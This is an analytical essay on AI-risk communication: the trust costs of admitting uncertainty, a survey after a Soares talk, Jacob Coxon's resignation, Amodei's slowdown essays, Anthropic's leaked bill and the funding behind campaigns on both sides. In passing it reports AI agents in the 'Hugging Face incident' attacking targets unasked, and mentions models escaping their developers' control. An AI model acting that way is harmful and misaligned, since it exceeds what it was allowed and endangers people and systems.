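Campaigners who leave out their doubts often assume that admitting them would make an audience trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

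People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. A campaigner who wants to admit doubt should therefore probably say "between 5% and 30%" rather than "we can't be sure". However, the experiments dealt with official statistics, which are based on measurements and have narrow ranges. Karnofsky put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe at between 10% and 90%, and listeners might reasonably conclude from so wide a range that he did not know.

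*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021), tested how more than 13,000 Americans and Danes responded to different descriptions of a vaccine. Some descriptions openly disclosed its good features, some openly disclosed bad ones, and others were vague and reassuring. Disclosing the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague descriptions did not make people more willing to take it, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

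Acceptance and trust can therefore move in opposite directions. For an AI risk campaigner, the equivalent of an unwelcome fact about a vaccine is that the median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5%, or that Yudkowsky has been wrong before. If the vaccine result carries over to AI, mentioning such facts would lose her some signatures now but make people readier to believe her later. A campaign that expects to need the public only once might accept the lower trust, but MIRI and ControlAI want an international ban that governments would have to maintain for decades, and voters who feel misled are unlikely to support one for that long.

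Neither experiment involved AI, and both measured trust soon after people had read a text. They provide little evidence of what happens when a confident warning turns out to be false, which campaigners with short deadlines should worry about most.

### An hour with a confident speaker

The Harvard event of March 2026 shows how one audience responded to a speaker who expresses very little doubt. Soares talked about the book for 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

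The change was smaller than those two figures suggest. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the rest, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so 70% is a conditional estimate and not a forecast.

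Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. They also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The contrast with the newcomers is sharp, but two people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing.

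Kestin and Soares interpret the results as evidence that the audience updated its beliefs in response to arguments. They may be right, since newcomers had the most to learn. But people who know little about a subject are also the least able to tell a good argument from a confident manner, and the survey can't show which of these changed their minds. Everyone heard the same speaker, and no comparison group heard someone who put the risk at 20%. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and some of this self-selected audience may have felt pressure to agree with him. The study also had no follow-up survey a month later.

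If a confident speaker does have this effect on newcomers, overstating the evidence does the most harm among the audiences that campaigners most want to reach. Newcomers, unlike experts, cannot readily discount an exaggerated claim, because they have no other estimate to compare it with unless the speaker supplies one.

### Whether alarming language encourages violence

Some critics argue that saying AI companies are about to kill everyone will eventually provoke somebody to attack those companies. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. The arrest does not establish a motive, let alone which article or speech produced it, so the case cannot prove the critics' claim.

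In American law, speech counts as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that calls for a treaty falls far short of that standard. The moral charge is more serious, because a speaker can foresee harm without intending it. Jacob Coxon's warning reached more than 100 million people in September. If one listener in ten million reacted to such a message with violence, there would be ten attackers. But the same would be true of any alarming message with an audience that large, even an accurate one, so an attack would not show that the warning was false or that the speaker was reckless.

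What campaigners say about remedies therefore matters at least as much as what they say about the danger. Soares tells people to call their representatives and to object when anybody claims that superintelligence is inevitable. He also told Clearer Thinking that closing any one AI lab would not stop the race, so by his own reasoning an attack on a single company would be useless as well as wrong. He does accept force by governments. If a country secretly built superintelligence in defiance of a ban, he would want others to try diplomacy first and, as a last resort, sabotage by special forces. He compares this to how states already deal with illegal nuclear programmes. Critics may still find it alarming, but it does not justify violence by private individuals, such as attacks with petrol bombs.

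Overstatement increases the danger of violence. People who hear that death is certain and very near may feel that they have nothing left to lose, whereas a warning that catastrophe is possible, and that experts disagree about how likely it is, leaves them reasons to wait for elections, courts and better evidence. Campaigners can reduce this risk without hiding their beliefs by condemning violence in the same speech as the warning, explaining why violence would fail, and saying exactly what they do not know, especially about dates.

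Governments, rather than lone attackers, caused the worst harm that Alexander attributes to a false alarm, and they acted on the advice of people who were sincere. In his review of the book, he recalls that fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, to prevent a disaster that never came.

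## Private fears and public statements at AI companies

In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that such a machine might wipe people out because it did not care about them, even if it was not evil. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the sentence about the threat to Altman at a hearing on 16 May 2023. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare, and asked whether he shared that concern.

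Altman said he expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he described GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature. He did not tell the senator that his own sentence had been about extinction. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

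This answer misled the committee. Blumenthal had stated a false belief about Altman's words, and Altman did not correct it. Altman probably still had the fear, since two weeks later he signed the 22-word statement on extinction. But the transcript does not show whether he meant to mislead, because a nervous witness may answer only the last part of a long question without planning to avoid the rest.

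### Why sincerity is hard to check

Here, a speaker is sincere if what they say in public matches what they say in private. A sincere speaker can still be wrong about the danger or have a financial interest in what they believe.

Outsiders can rarely compare what people at AI companies say in private with what they say in public, because they usually hear only the public statements. People who report private conversations choose which ones to report, and some former employees are not free to report any. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) says that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a clause against criticising the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Private remarks are not always more truthful than public ones. A new employee whose colleagues all fear extinction may exaggerate his own fear to fit in, just as an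 executive may play down hers for investors.

The usable evidence is therefore indirect. It includes testimony from people who left the companies, leaked documents, what executives wrote before they had a company to protect, and choices that required them to give something up. Much of it appeared in autumn 2026.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a thread of seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

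He also wrote that people at the companies believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this belief is "not a marketing stunt". Many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private. By his account, many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but carry on because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

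Coxon thought American companies might now agree to slow down together, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed them. He added that preventing a global race might take a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He had little to gain financially. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He still held shares in OpenAI, but his thread criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. He is therefore unlikely to have been promoting either company's products.

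His testimony has limits, though. He named no executive and quoted no conversation. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he cannot have known more than a fraction of its staff well. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He accused the company of behaving irresponsibly because it had decided to take part in the race and because he expected it to cut corners later.

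Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the rest of his reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

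Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's fear but not the timing, since Hubinger's period runs to about 2036 and Coxon had written of the end of this decade. The reply also complicates the claim about softened language, because at least one of the people Coxon worked with seems to say much the same thing in public as in private. Hubinger did not soften his language, and he had been just as frank in 2023, when he wrote that he would stop all progress towards AGI if he could.

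### What Amodei asked for

On the following Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

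He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes work with embedded supervisors in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
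3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei said explicitly that this was not a halt. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

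He is candid in the essay about the remedy he wants but milder about the danger, at least where he explains his reasons. The disaster he describes there is a hijacked internet and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although he has publicly put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong at up to 25%. The passage is also much milder than the post by Hubinger, who works for the same company.

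Proposing a slowdown is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account Anthropic would not lose its position. The first step is better evidence, because Anthropic took it alone and the evaluators could report things that embarrass the company.

### What the thread changed

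By the evening of 9 September, Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views. Some people may have been counted more than once, so the number who saw it was smaller, but probably few statements about AI risk have reached as many people.

The best-known measure of whether voters care about AI is a ranking of issues by Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, which repeatedly asks people to pick the most important issue from a short list. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. In March, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 and found that its importance was still rising fastest.

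*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses Blue Rose's AI polling as Democratic Party messaging because one report ended by identifying the language that "increases support for Democrats". That is a good reason to be careful with the slogans Blue Rose recommends, and perhaps with its emphasis on how fast AI is rising as an issue. It is a weaker reason to doubt where the firm ranks AI among voters' issues, since a firm that wanted to inflate the issue would be unlikely to place it in the bottom third. Similarly, only 6% of voters in a poll by The Argument named AI as one of their top two issues.

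All of this describes the situation before Coxon resigned, so it cannot show what effect his thread had. A week later, in the poll *Trump and AI* (2026), 76% of 1,007 likely American voters said safety was their top priority in AI, and 12% said innovation. Republicans were nearly as likely to choose safety (73%) as Democrats (80%). But the question only compared two priorities within AI, so it doesn't measure how much voters care about AI relative to other issues, such as grocery prices. The poll also cannot show a change in opinion without earlier results for the same question, because many Americans may already have preferred safety.

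Politicians and executives responded quickly. Sanders promised his bill. Altman and Elon Musk both reacted favourably to Amodei's essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), although Musk had dismissed Coxon's warning. An organised backlash against AI safety groups also began that month. On 29 September, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline that the United States and China could use to report AI incidents.

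Only some of this can be traced to the thread. Hubinger was plainly answering it, and Coxon's interviews would not have happened without it. The link to Amodei's essay is much less clear. The essay appeared four days later, but neither of the two reasons he gives is the resignation, and a plan that committed the company to letting in outside evaluators probably took longer than four days to prepare. The thread may have affected the essay's timing more than its content.

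The Accord had other possible causes too, including the Hugging Face incident, the speed of AI progress and the companies' own lobbying. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attributes the new political climate to both a summer of rogue AI incidents and employees who warned of disaster, without trying to separate their effects. Separating them would be hard, because even a daily poll would have had only four days to measure the thread's effect before the essay appeared.

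### The charge that companies understate the danger

Coxon complained that executives moderate their language. Earlier in the year, Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, had made a more demanding criticism of Anthropic. He asks how well an uninformed person would understand the situation from the company's average statement, with more weight given to the statements it promotes most. He does not claim that Anthropic hides its fears, and he accepts that anyone who goes looking will find frightening statements by Amodei.

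Weighting statements by how heavily a company promotes them can change the average considerably. Suppose statements are scored from 0 (business as usual) to 10 (this could kill everyone soon), and a company publishes one long essay that scores 8 and 20 product announcements that score 1. If it promotes them all equally, the average is (8 + 20 × 1) ÷ 21, or about 1.3. If it promotes the essay ten times as heavily as each announcement, the average is (10 × 8 + 20 × 1) ÷ 30, or about 3.3. The public would learn much more in the second case, even though the statements are the same.

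Bensinger's examples fit this pattern. When an interviewer asked him on stage, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Bensinger thinks that phrase means nothing to people outside the field. Anthropic has never put a warning on its front page asking people to write to Congress. Amodei told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy. Bensinger considers that description indefensible from someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

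He also rejects the usual defence that Anthropic is franker than other companies. Anthropic does well compared with an ordinary firm, which says nothing bad about its products unless the law requires it. But he thinks a firm building something that it believes may kill everybody should be raising "the loudest possible alarm bells".

This argument is strong because it compares public statements with one another and does not depend on guesses about Amodei's private beliefs. Anyone could repeat the comparison. But nobody seems to have done it systematically, and Bensinger's own summary of Anthropic's typical message is a parody.

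Amodei has frequently warned the public, too. In a deliberate effort to be heard, he wrote a 38-page essay in January and gave it to Axios in advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning of "civilization-level damage". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Bensinger quotes, thought the essay still implied that Anthropic had the technical problem under control, and that people skimming it might miss how many deaths Amodei considered possible.

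The message Bensinger was answering had offered another explanation, that these people sound less alarmed than MIRI because they are less alarmed. He replied that his criticism was compatible with believing that Anthropic might succeed. But inferring beliefs from tone is risky. Bensinger himself had concluded from a short book review by the philosopher Will MacAskill that MacAskill was not too worried. Buck Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" in the review, and Bensinger thanked him for the correction.

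In November, Amodei (2026) explained his optimism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of ending in disaster, and argues that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it.

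If Amodei does believe it, his calm tone is sincere. He can also agree with Hubinger, because a problem can be solvable even if nobody is on track to solve it. But people who read only that the risks can become very small would want to know that the head of alignment research at the same company sees no plan yet. An executive who makes the first point prominently therefore has good reason to mention the second.

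### The draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leak gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare Anthropic's public warnings with its private requests to lawmakers.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out when the government could block a model. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

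According to Hashim, the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Companies could pay the outside evaluators of their models, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws such as California's SB 53.

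Hashim notes some good provisions, including rules on company security and on models that escape containment, but he considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by a Republican and a Democrat. He also calls it rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaints about slow government. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a full day to say hello.

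Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino wrote that the draft put proposals Anthropic had made publicly for months into legal language, but did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include, and that some members of Congress would not support any bill that left state laws untouched. He also said that the damage thresholds came from Californian law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and thought it was probably time to re-examine the thresholds.

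Much of this is the usual argument for asking for less than one thinks is needed. Asking for less carries a duty of candour, and Anthropic met part of it, since any lawmaker could read Amodei's essay and see that he wanted more. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill is a request, not a full statement of what its drafters want.

But political realism does not explain why Anthropic's draft was weaker than a bill that already had sponsors from both parties. Mowshowitz thinks the company is more afraid of rules the government might enforce against it than of a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim similarly thinks Anthropic wants to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it. If they are right, the executives could sincerely believe their warnings and still have written a bill that put the company's interests first.

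In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The principles are much closer to his warnings than the draft was. He proposed them after the leak, so he may have wanted them all along, or the criticism may have persuaded him to add them.

### The charge that companies exaggerate it

Many people suspect the reverse of what Coxon and Bensinger allege, that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Alexander distinguishes three versions. The first is that danger is good advertising, because customers will assume that software able to kill everyone is also capable enough to be useful to their business. The second is that talk of extinction keeps plagiarism and water use out of the news. The third, and most popular, is regulatory capture, in which companies frighten governments into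 allowing only a few large, well-connected firms to build AI.

None of these requires anyone to lie. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf welcomes regulation of the industry but does not think its leaders should design it. Quartz similarly read Amodei's January essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement". The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears 12 times in the essay, and works as both a warning to governments and a promise to investors.

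Founders' fear of AI and their financial interest in it may also have a common source. People who think AI will be extraordinarily powerful are more likely than others to found an AI company and to fear the result. For these founders, the sincere message is also the profitable one, so they may never notice whether they are saying it because they believe it or because it is profitable.

### Alexander's reply

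Alexander thinks all three stories are "clearly false" and gives three reasons. First, experts without a stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites Hinton and Bengio, a survey of mostly academic researchers, and a series of employees who resigned to give warnings. The third pioneer of deep learning, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

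Second, the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Alexander reproduces part of a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies and hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account in which Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Altman's 2015 blog post also fits this argument.

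His third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells voters its product may kill them gives them a reason to ban it, and Sanders's bill would ban it until a new regulator had written rules.

These points are strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger, since nobody in 2013 could have been trying to raise the share price of a company founded years later. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that companies now use the danger to their advantage. Amodei was sincere in 2013, when he had no employees, investors or rivals, but the same belief may since have become convenient, and he may present or time it in ways that suit Anthropic. Similarly, the concern of independent experts shows that the warning is reasonable, but not why a particular company repeats it.

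Alexander's verdict on regulatory capture is too confident. His essay appeared on 15 October, the day before Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A bill that let companies pay unlicensed evaluators, overrode state laws and made models hard to block could serve those firms very well, even though the draft does not fit the popular version of the theory, in which a company demands rules so strict that small rivals cannot comply.

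Amodei answers the charge by saying that Anthropic has spent years informing the public about risks and arguing for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In November he added that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, that counts against the charge, because a company that only wanted to sell products would not have made those sacrifices. Their size is hard to know, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

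### Telling the explanations apart

An observation helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a reader thinks company leaders are equally likely to have real fears or to be exaggerating for publicity. Suppose also that testimony like Coxon's is five times as likely if the fears are real. After reading it, she should put the chance of exaggeration at 1 in 6. If Amodei's call for a slowdown is equally likely under both explanations, his essay should not change her estimate.

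| Observation | Leaders play down a real fear | Leaders exaggerate for publicity | Leaders seek rules that suit their company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei discussed the danger in 2013 | Expected | Unexpected | Little bearing |
| Altman let a senator think he had meant jobs | Expected | Unexpected | Little bearing |
| Coxon heard more fear in private than in public | Expected | Unexpected | Little bearing |
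| Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence | Fits the fear but not the playing down | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its warnings | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Anthropic admitted outside evaluators before any law required it | Possible | Possible | Possible |

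The publicity explanation fits the evidence least well. If it were right, executives would be calmer in private than in public, but the available testimony suggests the opposite. It also doesn't explain why the head of alignment research would announce that his employer lacks a plan. The first and third explanations both remain plausible, and they are compatible, since a chief executive may be more frightened than he sounds and still prefer the law that burdens his company least. However, the table draws mainly on Anthropic and contains very little evidence about executives elsewhere.

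Better tests are possible. A court case or another leak could reveal what executives write to each other when they expect no one else to read it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could report whether its staff describe the danger as its press office does. A company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, so researchers could compare its prospectus with its essays, though lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The strongest evidence about motives would be Anthropic's response to a strict law that took away its lead. A company would have more reason to support such a law if it mainly wanted to reduce the danger than if it mainly wanted to win.

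## Funding, affiliation and the charge of a coordinated campaign

People other than AI executives have also had their motives questioned. In the days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, allies of President Trump called the new wave of warnings a coordinated operation. Before the end of September, an industry watchdog had accused those allies of running a coordinated operation of their own. Both sides could cite real funding to support their accusations.

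Disclosure of interests means telling an audience about any payment, job, shareholding or relationship that gives a speaker a reason, other than believing it, to make a claim. Accusations about interests often conflate three charges that each need their own evidence: that somebody paid the speaker, that the speaker or the payer hid the payment, and that the claim is false.

### Payment, concealment and falsehood

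A claim is not false just because someone was paid to make it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about philanthropy, made this point to Fortune when a White House adviser blamed billionaires for public distrust of AI. Adelstein said the fact that some wealthy people agree that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

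Payment affects how much a viewer should learn from hearing a claim. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true, and an independent expert is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the expert endorse it should move her to 50%. A paid speaker who would read out the same script either way should leave her at 20%. She has no reason to go lower, though people often do when they treat the exposure of a funder as a refutation. If the speaker gives her an argument or a document that she can check herself, its value doesn't depend on who paid for the video.

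Funders also look for people who already agree with them, so a grant may pay for more speech without changing anybody's opinion. The audience can still get a false impression of how many people hold the view. Ten creators with one sponsor look like ten people who reached the same conclusion separately, even if all ten are sincere.

Concealment can damage trust even when the claim is true. In negotiation experiments by Rogers and colleagues, buyers who gave a misleading but true answer lost nearly as much trust as buyers who lied. In other experiments, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance but raised trust. A creator who names a sponsor may similarly persuade fewer viewers at first but keep more of their trust later. This is only an analogy, because neither set of experiments involved funding. Researchers could test it directly by showing people the same video with no label,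 with the word "ad" or with the payer's name, and measuring how much they trusted the creator before and after learning who had paid.

### Funded fellows in Washington

The best-known accusation against AI safety funders came from Politico in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI law. Critics feared that the network behind them would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence".

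"Covertly" was too strong, because Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship on its own website as fully funded, with congressional offices among the possible hosts. By the time of the Politico article, a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that its placements last one or two years and that Open Philanthropy was its first funder. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to the network.

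However, an advertisement for applicants does little to inform a constituent who meets a fellow in a senator's office and assumes the fellow is an ordinary staff member. A line in the fellow's email signature would have been more informative.

The salaries also don't show that the fellows gave bad advice. The AI researcher Deborah Raji made a more substantial criticism of a licensing system for AI developers that she said Open Philanthropy was promoting. She argued that only a few companies could cope with it and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Lawmakers can assess this version of the regulatory capture charge by reading the proposal, without knowing who pays the fellows.

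### Paid creators who warn about AI

AI safety donors spent most of the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions. More recently they have begun paying to reach the general public, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes. ControlAI's figures show why. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

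The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that in July 2026 nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in Berkeley for a month at a bootcamp of the same name, where they had to post a short video every day. Creators can more easily leave free lodging undisclosed than a fee, because nobody has paid them for any particular video.

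Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, does not share his sponsor's main fear. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously and wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described a much worse offer in a video on 5 September. By her account, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a large fee to warn that AI would kill everyone. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. She also said that other people pay creators to be optimistic about AI, and that most such deals stay secret. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), whose title means roughly "Who is making us anxious about AI?", treats her story as evidence that both sides pay for emotion that looks spontaneous.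 If the story is accurate, the firm wanted to hide who was paying and have Hossenfelder fake her feelings. But since nobody has identified the client, the story is not evidence against any particular safety group.

Huxiu also criticises an $8 million FLI campaign whose advertisements include a mother talking about her child's suicide. The fact that FLI paid to broadcast her story does not make it less true, but viewers would want to know that FLI also campaigns against superintelligence.

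### Money in elections

American campaign law makes some of this spending public. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but has to report its donors. A 501(c)(4) non-profit can also campaign on political issues, but usually doesn't have to name its donors.

In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes AI safeguards, and in July it gave another $20 million. It announced both gifts and said neither could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). Axios (2026) notes that Public First Action is tied to three super PACs that do support candidates. The restriction is therefore weaker than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

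Anthropic has been more open than Public First Action, the group it funds. By 30 June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so about $60 million came from other donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that the group presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

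The largest super PAC on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reports. Almost all of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife; and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

Anyone can look up those donors, but the advertisements give voters little reason to. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, covers more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement, from Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big, praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". Another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that another affiliate, American Mission, ran an advertisement for Gober that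 mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI.

Supporting candidates from both parties is not dishonest in itself, and Public First Action's super PACs do it too. But a voter who sees only a fight about MAGA will not guess that the sponsor cares about AI regulation. A campaigner who leads with jobs when she mainly fears extinction creates a similar false impression, though she is at least talking about AI.

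### Donors who stay anonymous

Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In spring 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency was offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message about competition with China. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes Lorenz's article at length. The agency had first approached creators with left-leaning audiences interested in family life. Two of them, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, marked their posts as advertisements but did not say who was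 paying.

According to Transformer, Build American AI also presented its mailing list as evidence of a "grassroots" movement, though it had built the list mostly through paid advertisements.

Even less is known about who funds Innovation Council Action, a non-profit run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about its donors, but it did find since-deleted web pages in which the group called worries about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use "hoaxes". The group may be less powerful than it sounds. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* describes a defunct super PAC and a failed YouTube video, so the $100 million figure is better read as a claim than as a record of spending.

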